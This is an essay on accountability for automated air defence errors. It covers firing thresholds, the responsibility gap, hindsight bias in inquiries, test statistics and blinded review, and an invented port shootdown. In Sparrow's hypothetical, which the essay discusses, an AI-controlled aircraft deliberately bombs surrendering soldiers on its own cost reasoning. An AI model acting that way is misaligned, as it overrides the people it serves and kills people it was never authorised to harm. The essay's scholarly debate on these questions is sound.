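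With the earlier firing threshold of 0.829, an operator's report that a track is an airliner needs to be right only a little over 17% of the time to be worth acting on. An operator who wanted to fire on a track that did not meet the criteria would have to be right about 83% of the time. So where airliners are common, operators should have wide freedom to stop launches and very little to start them. The figures change if attackers learn to pose as airliners, because operators' reports will then be wrong more often. They also change with the aircraft, and on a plain count of deaths, a report that the track is a friendly two-seat jet would have to be right about 97% of the time.

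Some systems have no abort control, or leave too little time to use it. Whoever approves such a system accepts that it will sometimes fire on an aircraft that somebody knows is civilian, and has to defend that as part of the rule.

### Sparrow's responsibility gap

So far there has always been someone to ask. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, argues that with some weapons there would not be. He imagines an aircraft, controlled by sophisticated artificial intelligence, that deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons. Nothing has malfunctioned. The machine had its reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human being who did this would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asks whom we should try instead. His argument runs as follows:

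1. It is a condition of fighting a just war that someone can take responsibility for the deaths in it, above all the deaths of civilians.
2. The programmers are not responsible. They may have warned the buyers that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, and a system that learns from experience will make choices they could neither predict nor control.
3. The commander is not responsible, because the machine chose its own target and his orders did not determine the choice.
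4. The machine is not responsible, because we could hold it responsible only if we could punish it, and it cannot suffer in the way that punishment requires.
5. Using such a weapon is therefore unethical.

Sparrow supports the opening premise by appealing to respect. If nobody accepts responsibility for killing our enemies, he writes, we treat them "like vermin". He adds that their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why they were killed. He accepts that accidents happen in any war, and objects only to weapons that by their nature typically leave nobody responsible.

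Sparrow compares the programmers to parents, whom we do not hold responsible for what their children do after leaving home. He considers punishing a robot by docking its wages or locking it up, but doubts that either would count as punishment unless we could feel sympathy for the robot and would owe it something if it proved innocent. A robot like that would be a moral person, so sending it to war in place of a soldier would no longer spare anyone. An army could simply declare the commander responsible, but Sparrow thinks this would sometimes punish an officer for something he did not control, so using the weapon is unfair either to its victims or to the officer.

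On Sparrow's account, the argument does not cover weapons like today's automated air defences. He compares existing autonomous weapons to long-range artillery, where the officer who gives the order accepts the risk that a shell will miss its target. A battery that applies criteria its crew entered does not choose anything in his sense. The argument would begin to apply if the system revised those criteria itself.

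But he also asks whether we can still hold a pilot responsible when cockpit software wrongly labels an object as friend or foe and the pilot has no time to check. The same question arises for an analyst who relies on a decision-support system, even though a person makes the final decision.

### From blame to risk

The premise about the commander is the weakest. Sparrow defends it by comparing autonomous weapons with child soldiers, who make their own decisions but are too young to be fully responsible for them. In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2016) reply that Joseph Kony and his adult lieutenants are clearly responsible for killings by the children whom their Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed in central Africa. Anyone who gives a dangerous task to someone not competent to do it is negligent, and therefore responsible for the result. For example, someone who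 hands a learner the car keys and stays at home cannot put all the blame on the learner.

They accept that some killings leave a gap in responsibility. In 1993 two ten-year-old boys in England abducted and killed a toddler, James Bulger. If the boys' parents could not have foreseen it, no one was fully responsible. But nobody had armed those boys and sent them out to kill, whereas a commander who switches on an automatic mode has deployed a weapon and knows roughly what it may do.

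Simpson and Müller admit that careful delegation can still end in a disaster that is nobody's fault. They compare weapons with bridges. Engineers have to build a bridge that withstands the loads and weather a regulator specifies, and drivers have to respect the weight limit. If the bridge falls in a flood so rare that nobody should have spent money preparing for it, nobody is to blame for the deaths. They call the reliability that morality or law requires of a system its tolerance level. For some products, a single failure cannot show whether the maker met that level. If a malaria drug is allowed to cause hallucinations in up to one patient in 1,000, one hallucinating patient doesn't show whether the drug exceeds that limit.

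Applied to an automatic mode that shoots down an airliner, their scheme gives these results:

| What went wrong | Who is to blame |
|---|---|
| The ministry required too little reliability | The ministry |
| The software fell short of the required reliability | The manufacturer |
| An officer used the mode in traffic it was not approved for | The officer |
| Nothing: everyone met a properly set standard | Nobody |

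The last row concerns only blame, so it differs from Sparrow's conclusion, though the two may sound alike. The drug company knew that its product would harm some patients, so it may owe them compensation even if it was right to sell the drug. A ministry that approves an automatic mode with a known error rate is in much the same position, and it can tell victims' families who approved the mode and why.

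This reply works only if some error rate above zero is acceptable. One could object that sending machines into battle protects a country's soldiers by shifting the risk to foreign civilians, who never agreed to it and gain nothing. Simpson and Müller answer that these civilians are already in a war, so their risk should be compared with what they would face from an all-human force. They require that the machines expose non-combatants to less risk of wrongful death than human forces would, and that this risk be as low as technology allows.

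A lower total number of deaths is not enough, as they show with policies for a population of 20 million, two of which they take from the philosopher James Lenman:

| Policy | Risk of death | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| Halve everyone's risk | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| Sacrifice a minority | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people; 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
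| Help some more than others | None for 10 million people; 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |

Sacrificing a minority saves more lives than halving everyone's risk, but it makes one million people five times as likely to die as before. Nobody could justify it to them by pointing to the benefit for others. The bottom policy is also unequal, but it makes everyone safer. Simpson and Müller think that robots that meet their conditions would do the same, because soldiers gain the most and civilians still gain something.

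This principle can conflict with the expected-loss rule behind a firing threshold. Suppose that with human crews defending a city, missiles would kill 100 residents during a war and mistaken shots would kill 20 airline passengers. An automatic mode would reduce the residents' deaths to 40 but increase the passengers' to 30. Total deaths would fall from 120 to 70, so the expected-loss rule favours the automatic mode. Simpson and Müller's principle counts against it, because the passengers' risk rises by half for the sake of other people. To satisfy the principle, the ministry would have to reroute flights or tighten the firing criteria until the passengers were also safer than before.

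The comparison is harder to make when missiles arrive too fast for human crews to engage. An all-human defence would then hardly ever fire, so it would hardly ever hit an airliner. Any automatic mode would add to the passengers' risk, and a strict reading of the principle would forbid it however many residents it saved. That seems too strict, because a government could reasonably accept a tiny extra risk to passengers to save thousands of people in the city. But it would then be justifying the system by the number of lives saved, and could not tell the passengers that the system had made them safer.

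### Commanders and honest mistakes

Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that the military chain of command can solve Sparrow's problem. This is plausible as a moral claim, since officers already routinely answer for operations in which they chose none of the individual shots.

The legal doctrine of command responsibility makes commanders liable for failing to prevent or punish crimes by forces under their control when they knew, or should have known, about them. Heller, in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), notes that nearly all scholars think it does not apply to machines, because a machine is not a subordinate who can commit a crime. It does apply if a person uses the machine to commit one. Prosecutors do not have to name that person. The Yugoslav tribunal held that they need only show that the perpetrators belonged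 to a group under the commander's control, which helps when dozens of programmers and operators were involved. But if everyone made an honest mistake, there was no crime for the commander to prevent or punish.

Heller thinks this is no reason to ban autonomous weapons, because honest mistakes by human soldiers are not war crimes either. If wind unexpectedly carries bombs aimed at a military base into a nearby street, neither the bombardier nor his commander is guilty of a war crime. On Heller's view, an accountability gap counts against autonomous weapons only if it is larger than the gap for human soldiers. He thinks the important question is which makes more of these mistakes, and he expects machines eventually to make fewer.

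Bo, in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), agrees that mistakes in war already go unaccounted for but does not accept that this is inevitable. She also objects that Heller compares people with machines, although armed forces mostly combine the two and each affects the other's errors. She cites a report by +972 Magazine on Lavender, a system the Israeli army used to mark people in Gaza as targets. One source said that staff often spent about 20 seconds on each target, just to make sure it was a man. If they bombed the wrong person, it would make little sense to record the error as only the staff's or only the software's. There are also no good statistics on human targeting errors to compare with the machine's.

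Heller's point defeats the simple argument that machines would introduce unpunished mistakes into a practice that had none. But human and machine mistakes can call for different responses even if they are equally common. A tired gunner who misreads a display may be the only one to make that mistake, but if software misreads a certain kind of descent, every battery that runs it may do the same, and one correction could fix them all. That strengthens the case for a duty to look for recurring errors. Heller accepts part of this, saying that an operator could hardly plead ignorance if he kept using a weapon he knew had behaved unpredictably. After a Patriot battery shot down the Tornado in 2003, commanders knew that automatic mode could kill friendly airmen. Anyone judging the loss of the F/A-18 ten days later therefore has to ask whether putting launchers on standby was a sufficient response.

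Bo expects criminal law to focus more on omissions, such as a failure to supervise, and on whether people could foresee the risk they took. When she wrote, nobody had faced prosecution for a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon or AI-enabled targeting. She acknowledges that her proposals could lead to the nearest human being blamed for failures of the whole system. This happened in aviation, where investigators continued to focus on the pilot as automation took over more of the flying. A law against failing to stop a launch could likewise be used to blame a sergeant who had ten seconds and no radio. Such a law would be fair only where the supervisor had a real chance to recognise the error. Otherwise the people who designed the job should answer for the error.

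### Whether only a being that can regret may decide to kill

Some critics would object even if everyone in the chain answered for their part, because they think killing is too grave to leave to something that cannot be troubled by it. Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer, whom Heller quotes, say that humanitarian norms are lost when the killing no longer weighs on any combatant's mind. Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser make the related objection that machines cannot act for the right reasons. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* rejects their argument and Sparrow's, and finds nothing wrong in principle with autonomous weapons.

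Heller's basic reply is that machines do not decide to kill. They apply rules, and the people who chose the rules made the decision. The US Navy's Mark 46 torpedo, in service since the 1960s, seeks out any submarine within range, and few people would say that the torpedo decides whom to kill. This seems right for a battery with preset criteria. The people who decided are capable of regret, but they decided in advance and in general. Whether that is enough depends on what purpose regret is supposed to serve.

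Expecting to regret a killing might improve the decision, because a person who knows he will have to live with it may look again at the altitude display. Heller doubts that this happens much in combat, where most soldiers are trying to survive. He also cites studies in which drone operators had far lower rates of post-traumatic stress disorder than soldiers in close combat, though this is a poor measure of regret, since people can deeply regret a killing without becoming ill. A better reason for doubt is that a missile crew can expect to regret either error, whether it kills passengers or lets shipmates die. These regrets favor opposite choices, and neither helps the crew identify the aircraft in the forty seconds left.

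A commander's regret can serve this purpose at least as well, because he has time to act on it. While setting the criteria, he can imagine explaining a destroyed airliner to the passengers' families and ask for another check. But he may think about a rate of error, which is easier to accept than the loss of a particular aircraft with people in it. This argument is therefore a reason to make commanders think hard about the people their rules may kill, but it does not show that someone has to feel the weight of each launch.

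Regret might also honour the victim. Sparrow's remark about vermin draws on the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who held that whatever we intentionally do to someone must be aimed at him as a subject and express an attitude towards him. Simpson and Müller reply that what counts as disrespectful depends partly on convention, and they expect people to get used to robots as shoppers got used to self-checkout machines. Artillery kills people whom the gunners never see, and few now call this disrespectful. *Robots and Respect* (2016) argues more directly that autonomous weapons show no less respect than weapons we already accept.

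The appeal to habit is weak, because people can also get used to treating each other badly. But Nagel's requirement does not distinguish human from automatic fire in a mistaken shootdown. The crew of the Vincennes did not aim at the passengers of Flight 655 as subjects, because they did not know the passengers were there. If anything honours people who die like this, it is the care others took beforehand and what they do afterwards. A commander can learn who the passengers were and meet their families, so that his regret is about them and not only about a flaw in the software.

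Regret can be fitting even though the commander never chose to fire on that aircraft. Williams's lorry driver, the standard example of agent-regret, did not choose to hit the child either, only to drive. The commander chose to switch on a weapon that he knew might kill the wrong people, which connects him to the deaths at least as closely. He can stand by that choice and still feel agent-regret about the passengers. If he was careless about the criteria, he should also feel remorse. The case is less clear for a programmer who wrote one part of the tracking software years earlier. She may be horrified, but so many other people's choices came between her work and the launch that it would be strange to expect her to feel as the commander does.

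The commander is answerable because he had the authority to switch on the mode and used it. His regret adds nothing to this, though it may make him more willing to explain himself. Sparrow's premise about the machine, that whatever we hold responsible must be able to suffer, suggests that regret does make someone answerable. But an officer who feels no regret can still face a court-martial, and a blameless driver may feel great regret and have nothing to answer for. It is fair to ask the commander for an explanation whether or not he deserves punishment, which removes much of Sparrow's worry about treating officers unjustly.

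That depends on someone having made the choice. Because the Army's 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, a battery could be in that mode without its commander having considered whether it suited the air traffic. If such a battery shot down an airliner, the commander should have to explain why he didn't change the setting. Whoever chose the default should have to explain that choice too, although they may have moved to another post by then and never felt responsible for the deaths.

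## Assessing a system before use and a decision afterwards

When a commander has to explain a launch, the people judging him usually know what the missile hit. Experiments since the 1970s suggest that this knowledge changes how they judge him, even when they try to ignore it.

### What knowing the result does to a reviewer

Hindsight bias is the tendency to overestimate how foreseeable a result was. The best-known experiments date from 1975, and a medical journal reprinted them as Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003). Students in Israel read a short account of an unfamiliar event, such as a British campaign against the Gurkas of Nepal in 1814, and estimated the probability of each of four possible outcomes. Some also read a final sentence that stated the ending. Different groups read different endings, so most of these sentences were false. Whichever ending students read, they rated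 it an average of 10.8 percentage points more probable than students who had read none did.

Another class read the endings but had to answer as if they didn't know them. They still overrated the reported ending by 9.2 points. Students who had to guess what uninformed students would say did little better, overrating it by 8.7 points. The endings also changed which details seemed important. Students who read that the British had won gave much more weight to a remark that British officers had learned caution from early defeats. Likewise, an altitude reading that nobody noticed at the time may look like the obvious clue once investigators know that the aircraft was an airliner.

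An error of this size could reverse a verdict. Suppose the evidence before a launch made it 85% likely that an aircraft was hostile, just above the 0.829 threshold in the earlier airliner example. A reviewer who learns that it was an airliner and overestimates how likely that seemed before the launch by 10.8 points will put the probability of hostility at about 74% and conclude that the crew should have held fire.

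*Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in the open-science group FORRT's catalogue of replications, lists one successful attempt to repeat the experiments and two failures. The successful one, by Chen and colleagues (2021), tested 890 people and found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations. One of the failures, *Hindsight Bias* by Seda and colleagues (2025), found an effect of only 0.12 standard deviations among 431 Brazilians. The other is from 2024. Both failures also studied depressive symptoms and report their results in nearly the same words, so they may describe the same data. The effect may be weaker than it first seemed, at least for events that mean little to the people judging them.

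A military inquiry has more in common with a trial than with a planning meeting. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, asked 76 Stanford students to judge a city's decision about a drawbridge. The city could pay $100,000 a year for a winter operator who would prevent a flood costing $1 million, so the operator was worth hiring if the annual chance of a flood exceeded 10%. One group heard the evidence at a planning meeting before any flood, and 24% of them chose to hire. A second group heard nearly the same evidence at a trial after a flood, and 57.7% held the city liable for not hiring. The judge warned a third group about hindsight and asked them to think of other ways events could have turned out, but 56.0% still held the city liable.

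Students who held the city liable gave roughly the same probabilities as students who had chosen to hire in advance. Some may have decided whom to blame and then picked a probability on the side of 10% that supported their decision, and a reviewer could do the same with a firing threshold. The study was small, and trials encourage people to assign blame more than planning meetings do, which may explain part of the difference, though an inquiry into a shootdown also encourages blame.

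Outcome bias can distort a verdict even when everyone agrees on the probabilities. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 students to rate the thinking behind 15 medical decisions on a scale from −3 to 3. In one case, a physician went ahead with a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. The average rating was 0.85 when the patient survived and −0.05 when he died. Across the matched cases, a good outcome raised the rating by 0.70. When the researchers asked eight of the students about this, seven said that outcomes should not count.

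In another of their experiments, people rated a choice between gambles lower if the rejected option would have paid more, even though they knew the odds. In effect, they were grading decisions by calculated regret.

*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart operation case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one ending. The ending's effect on their ratings was between 0.77 and 1.1 standard deviations, larger than in the original study. Some of the original students had remembered their rating for one ending and repeated it for the other, which the new participants could not do. Even people who said that outcomes should not count showed an effect of 0.64 standard deviations. A reviewer's sincere promise to ignore the outcome therefore gives little protection against this bias.

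People may also judge a machine's decision differently from a human's. *AI in the Sky* (Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz, 2019) describes three surveys in which a human drone pilot, an AI or an autonomous drone had to decide whether to launch a missile strike on a terrorist compound, endangering a child, or cancel it and risk a terrorist attack. Only 72% of respondents were comfortable judging the AI morally, and only 51% were comfortable judging the drone. Those who were comfortable applied the same norm to machines and people, and more than 80% thought that the strike should go ahead. But they blamed the human pilot less for launching than for cancelling, apparently because they saw him as part of a chain of command that supported the strike. They were less ready to see a machine as part of that chain.

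Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz, in *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, compared American and Japanese judgements of a different dilemma, in which several people will die unless someone sacrifices one. Earlier American studies had found that people blame robots more for failing to intervene, and the new experiments found similar patterns in both countries. These experiments do not replicate the strike surveys, but both sets of studies give reviewers a reason to decide whether the evidence supported a launch before they learn whether a person or a program made the choice.

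### What to settle before switching a system on

Hindsight needs a result to work on, so a ministry can judge a system most fairly before it has fired at anyone. A written approval also gives later reviewers something to compare events with. Suppose that a ministry is considering an automatic mode for a battery that guards a port against cruise missiles. (The details and figures are invented.)

The approval should first state the firing threshold and the weights behind it. This ministry assumes that a mistaken launch would kill 150 airline passengers and that a missile would kill 30 people in the port. It counts all deaths equally, which gives a threshold of 0.83.

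The approval should also give the error rates for the traffic that the ministry expects. The ministry plans to use the mode only during missile raids, with civilian airspace closed, when about half the tracks will be missiles. A missile is 14 times as likely as a harmless aircraft to produce a low, fast track that does not answer IFF queries. Under the planned conditions, such a track has a 0.93 probability of being a missile. If the airspace opens and only one track in 50 is a missile, the probability falls to 0.22. The approval can therefore cover raids with the airspace closed, but not open airspace where missiles are this rare.

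Next, testers should see what happens when equipment fails. They can block IFF replies, cut the link to air traffic control or misalign the radar, an error reportedly made by the crew of the launcher that destroyed Flight 752. Some loss of performance is unavoidable, but it would be dangerous for the display to keep showing 0.93 after the IFF receiver has stopped working.

Testers should measure the time left for a veto with real crews, preferably late in a night shift. Suppose the screen displays a warning 15 seconds before launch. If half the operators need more than 11 seconds to understand the track, half will have less than four seconds to decide and press the button. The ministry should not then count the operator as a reliable safeguard, even if the button works.

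Finally, the approval has to specify when the crew must leave automatic mode. This is easy to neglect because nobody has an urgent reason to switch the mode off when a raid ends. The ministry sets three conditions for staying in automatic mode: closed airspace, a working link to air traffic control and a confirmed missile within the last 90 minutes. If any condition lapses, the commander must return the battery to manual approval. He may delay this once, for ten minutes, if he records a reason.

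The software could make the switch itself in case the commander forgets, but an enemy could then turn off the port's fastest defence by jamming the link. The ministry chooses to rely on the commander. That is defensible, but the ministry should record the choice.

### How much a clean test record proves

Suppose that testers run N friendly aircraft past the system and it never fires at one. If the true chance of a false engagement is p, and the trials are independent, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)^N. The 95% upper bound on p is the rate at which a clean record would occur only 5% of the time:

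(1 − p)^N = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ N

Testers therefore need about 30,000 error-free trials to show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, and even that many may not be enough. The table assumes that 500 airliners a day pass a system left in automatic mode all year, and that every mistaken shot brings one down.

| Clean, independent trials | Highest rate consistent with them | Airliners lost per year at that rate |
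|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 1,825 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 18 |
| 5.5 million | 1 in 1.8 million | 0.1 |

A good system can easily fail such a test. A system with a true error rate of 1 in 20,000, half the allowed rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 trials without an error. If it makes one error, testers need about 47,000 trials in total to show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000.

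The trials also have to be independent. Suppose testers complete 30,000 runs in 30 days, but errors come mainly from radio interference that lasts all day. They have sampled only 30 days of interference, so the upper bound is closer to 10% of days than to 1 in 10,000 flights. Recording the same aircraft a thousand times as it crosses the radar also doesn't produce a thousand independent trials.

Testers can collect enough realistic trials by connecting the system to live air traffic with its launchers disabled and recording each time it would have fired. At 500 flights a day, 30,000 trials would take 60 days. But peacetime traffic includes little jamming and few fighters returning with broken transponders, like the Tornado shot down in 2003. Simulation can add such cases, but only those its designers think of. After a software update, testers can rely on the old trials only if they can show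 that the update left the relevant behaviour unchanged.

A ministry is unlikely to run 5.5 million realistic trials, but it can reduce how often passengers face the risk. If the battery spends only 20 hours a year in automatic mode, about 417 airliners will pass in that time, even with the airspace open. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, the chance of losing one falls to about 4% a year. Strict rules on when to leave automatic mode may therefore protect passengers more than another year of tests.

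The same calculation applies to a target list from decision-support software. If analysts compare a random 300 of 3,000 entries with recent images and find no mistakes, about 1% of the list, or 30 buildings, could still be wrong. A commander who approves the whole list should know this.

### What weapons reviews and test rules require

The law requires much less than this. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I obliges a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The article sets no maximum error rate, prescribes no test and doesn't require the state to publish its findings. Since shooting down cruise missiles is lawful, a lawyer could reasonably approve the port battery without asking what happens when the airspace reopens.

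The United States is not a party to the Protocol, but Pentagon rules require legal reviews of weapons. The January 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons also requires senior officials to review many of them before development and again before fielding. Supervised systems that defend bases and crewed ships or vehicles against sudden or mass attacks are exempt from this senior review if they target equipment. These systems have a long history, which may explain the exemption. But Patriot, which would probably qualify, shot down two friendly jets in 2003.

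Exempt systems still have to pass realistic tests, and testers must check that later changes have not weakened their safety features. The directive does not specify a number of trials. It also calls for displays that trained operators can readily understand and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Because it covers weapon systems, it may not apply to software that only proposes targets. The revision that President Trump ordered in June 2026 may change any of these rules.

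### Reviewing a launch without knowing the result

Warnings about hindsight seem to do little, so reviewers should judge a launch before they learn what it hit. One team, which will inevitably know the result, secures the logs and prepares a file that ends at the moment of launch. The file contains the radar data, what each screen showed, the voice recordings, the software version and criteria, and every message that reached the unit, all timestamped.

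Interviews with the crew are less reliable. Fischhoff describes a related study in which people estimated the probabilities of possible events on President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union. Afterwards, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened. An honest operator could similarly remember having doubts about a track when he had none.

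A second team sees only this file. Its members write down how likely the target was to be hostile and whether the rules permitted the launch. They also write out how the opposite result could have happened. Kamin and Rachlinski note that the successful attempts to reduce hindsight bias made people state such reasons, whereas the judge in their experiment only asked jurors to think about them.

Reviewers who see only disasters will guess the outcome of every case. Organisers should mix in launches that stopped real missiles, alarms that operators rejected and occasions when a crew held fire. If they choose these cases at random, they can also estimate how common a mistake is. Suppose crews break a firing rule in 50 of 250 engagements, and one of these breaches kills the wrong people. An inquiry into that disaster would find one breach, but a review of 25 engagements chosen at random would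 find about five and show that the problem is widespread.

Concealing the result is harder in a famous case. Any naval officer would recognise a cruiser that fights gunboats while an aircraft takes off from an Iranian airfield. Organisers could change the location and the types of aircraft, or give two panels the same file with different endings. Any difference between the panels' verdicts would show how much the ending influenced them.

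The result is sometimes fair evidence about the decision. Baron and Hershey accept that a bad outcome is a reasonable ground for suspicion when a reviewer lacks information that the decision-maker had. A series of outcomes can also improve estimates of error rates. Reviewers should therefore learn the result after recording their first verdict, and be free to change it. But if they do, they should have to name the fact that persuaded them and explain who could have known it before the launch.

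Each decision about preparation needs its own file, ending at the time of that decision. A panel reviewing the 04:50 decision on whether to reopen the airspace should not read about a launch at 05:09.

Repair doesn't depend on any of these verdicts, so a government can acknowledge the deaths and make a first payment before any panel meets.

### An invented incident at the port

The ministry approves the battery's automatic mode on the conditions described above. Some months later, there is a raid:

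| Time | What the logs show |
|---|---|
| 02:40 | Missiles approach; controllers close the airspace and the commander switches on automatic mode |
| 04:05 | Last confirmed missile |
| 04:50 | Controllers reopen the airspace for an evacuation flight; the commander acknowledges their message but does not tell the operator |
| 05:02 | The link to air traffic control fails; the operator tells the commander |
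| 05:09:10 | A low, fast track does not answer IFF; the screen shows 0.93 and announces a launch |
| 05:09:25 | The system fires |

During those 15 seconds, the operator radios air traffic control and gets no answer. The track is a small turboprop with a failed transponder, and all 18 people aboard die.

An inquiry that starts from the wreckage might focus on the operator, because he was the last person who could have prevented the launch. The reviewers who see only the file find that he was justified in letting it proceed. He had reported the broken link, he believed that the airspace was closed, the screen showed a probability above the threshold, and he used his few seconds to look for better information.

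The commander knew that two of the three conditions had lapsed. He says he expected another wave of missiles, which was reasonable, but the approval already allowed for this by letting him record that reason and keep the mode on until 05:00. He did not record it, and the mode was still on at 05:09. The reviewers find his decision to leave it on unjustified on the evidence he had. Whether he committed a crime is a separate question that depends on what he realised about the risk, and the panel leaves it to prosecutors.

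The software worked as its designers intended. Its figure of 0.93 was correct for closed airspace, but after 04:50 it should have shown 0.22. At 0.22 the system should not have fired, even if someone had known that the aircraft could carry only 18 people, which would have lowered the threshold to 0.375. Airspace routinely reopens after a raid, so the ministry could have foreseen the problem, but its testers never tried the software with reopened airspace. The reviewers therefore fault the approval and recommend that every battery with this software stop using the figure until someone corrects it.

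The families have a strong legal claim, because the commander neglected a feasible precaution and the state is responsible for his conduct. If he had followed every condition and the aircraft had strayed into closed airspace, their claim would have been weaker, but they would still deserve an acknowledgement, an explanation and help with their losses.

Suppose instead that the track had been a missile, and the logs had been identical up to the launch:

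| | Finding after the turboprop's destruction | Finding if the track had been a missile |
|---|---|---|
| **Operator** | Justified | Justified |
| **Commander** | Unjustified in leaving automatic mode on | The same |
| **System** | Worked as designed, but the approval missed a foreseeable fault | The same |
| **Victims' claim** | Acknowledgement, explanation and reparation | None |

Without a sample of successful engagements, nobody would have investigated the second version, and the fault would have remained until another aircraft took off after a raid.

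The sample may also change how the service treats the commander. If investigators check 12 other raids and find that nine commanders left automatic mode on after the airspace reopened, the procedure is probably bad. This commander's decision is still unjustified, but punishing him alone would be unfair and would leave the other batteries as dangerous as before.

### Secrecy, missing records and in-house inquiries

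Armed forces can object that much of this information would help an enemy. An enemy who knows the battery's criteria can design a missile to fly like an airliner, and one who knows the conditions for automatic mode can jam the link. This is a good reason to restrict access to the approval file, but a weaker reason to keep it from judges or legislators with security clearance, or to withhold the findings. The families mostly want to know what happened, who knew about it and whether it could happen again, and a government can usually tell them without publishing a radar's limits. The Navy published its Gettysburg investigation with some passages removed.

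Records may also be missing, either because an enemy destroyed the control station or because a small launcher did not record anything. Reviewers then have to rely more on testimony, which hindsight may distort, and on the outcome, which is more useful as evidence when there is little else. If a state could have kept records and did not, a court deciding the victims' claim should presume that the missing logs would have hurt the state's case. Otherwise the state could gain by losing them. The same presumption would be unfair in a criminal trial of the operator, who probably had no control over the archive. A simpler remedy is to forbid automatic mode on any battery without a working recorder.

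The hardest objection is that the service concerned often runs the inquiry. It has the experts and can reach the evidence quickly, but it has to judge its own training, orders and equipment. The same problem arises in civil aviation, where under the rules the country in which an aircraft crashes normally leads the investigation. Iran therefore investigated the loss of Flight 752 after its own forces had shot it down.

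Concealing the result from reviewers would prevent them from being more lenient because the victims were foreign. Such leniency is one possible explanation for the mild verdict on the Vincennes. But the team that prepares the file would still know the result, and it could leave out an awkward message or choose a flattering sample of successes. An outside body should therefore secure the logs, prepare the files and pick the sample, even if serving officers make up most of the review panel.
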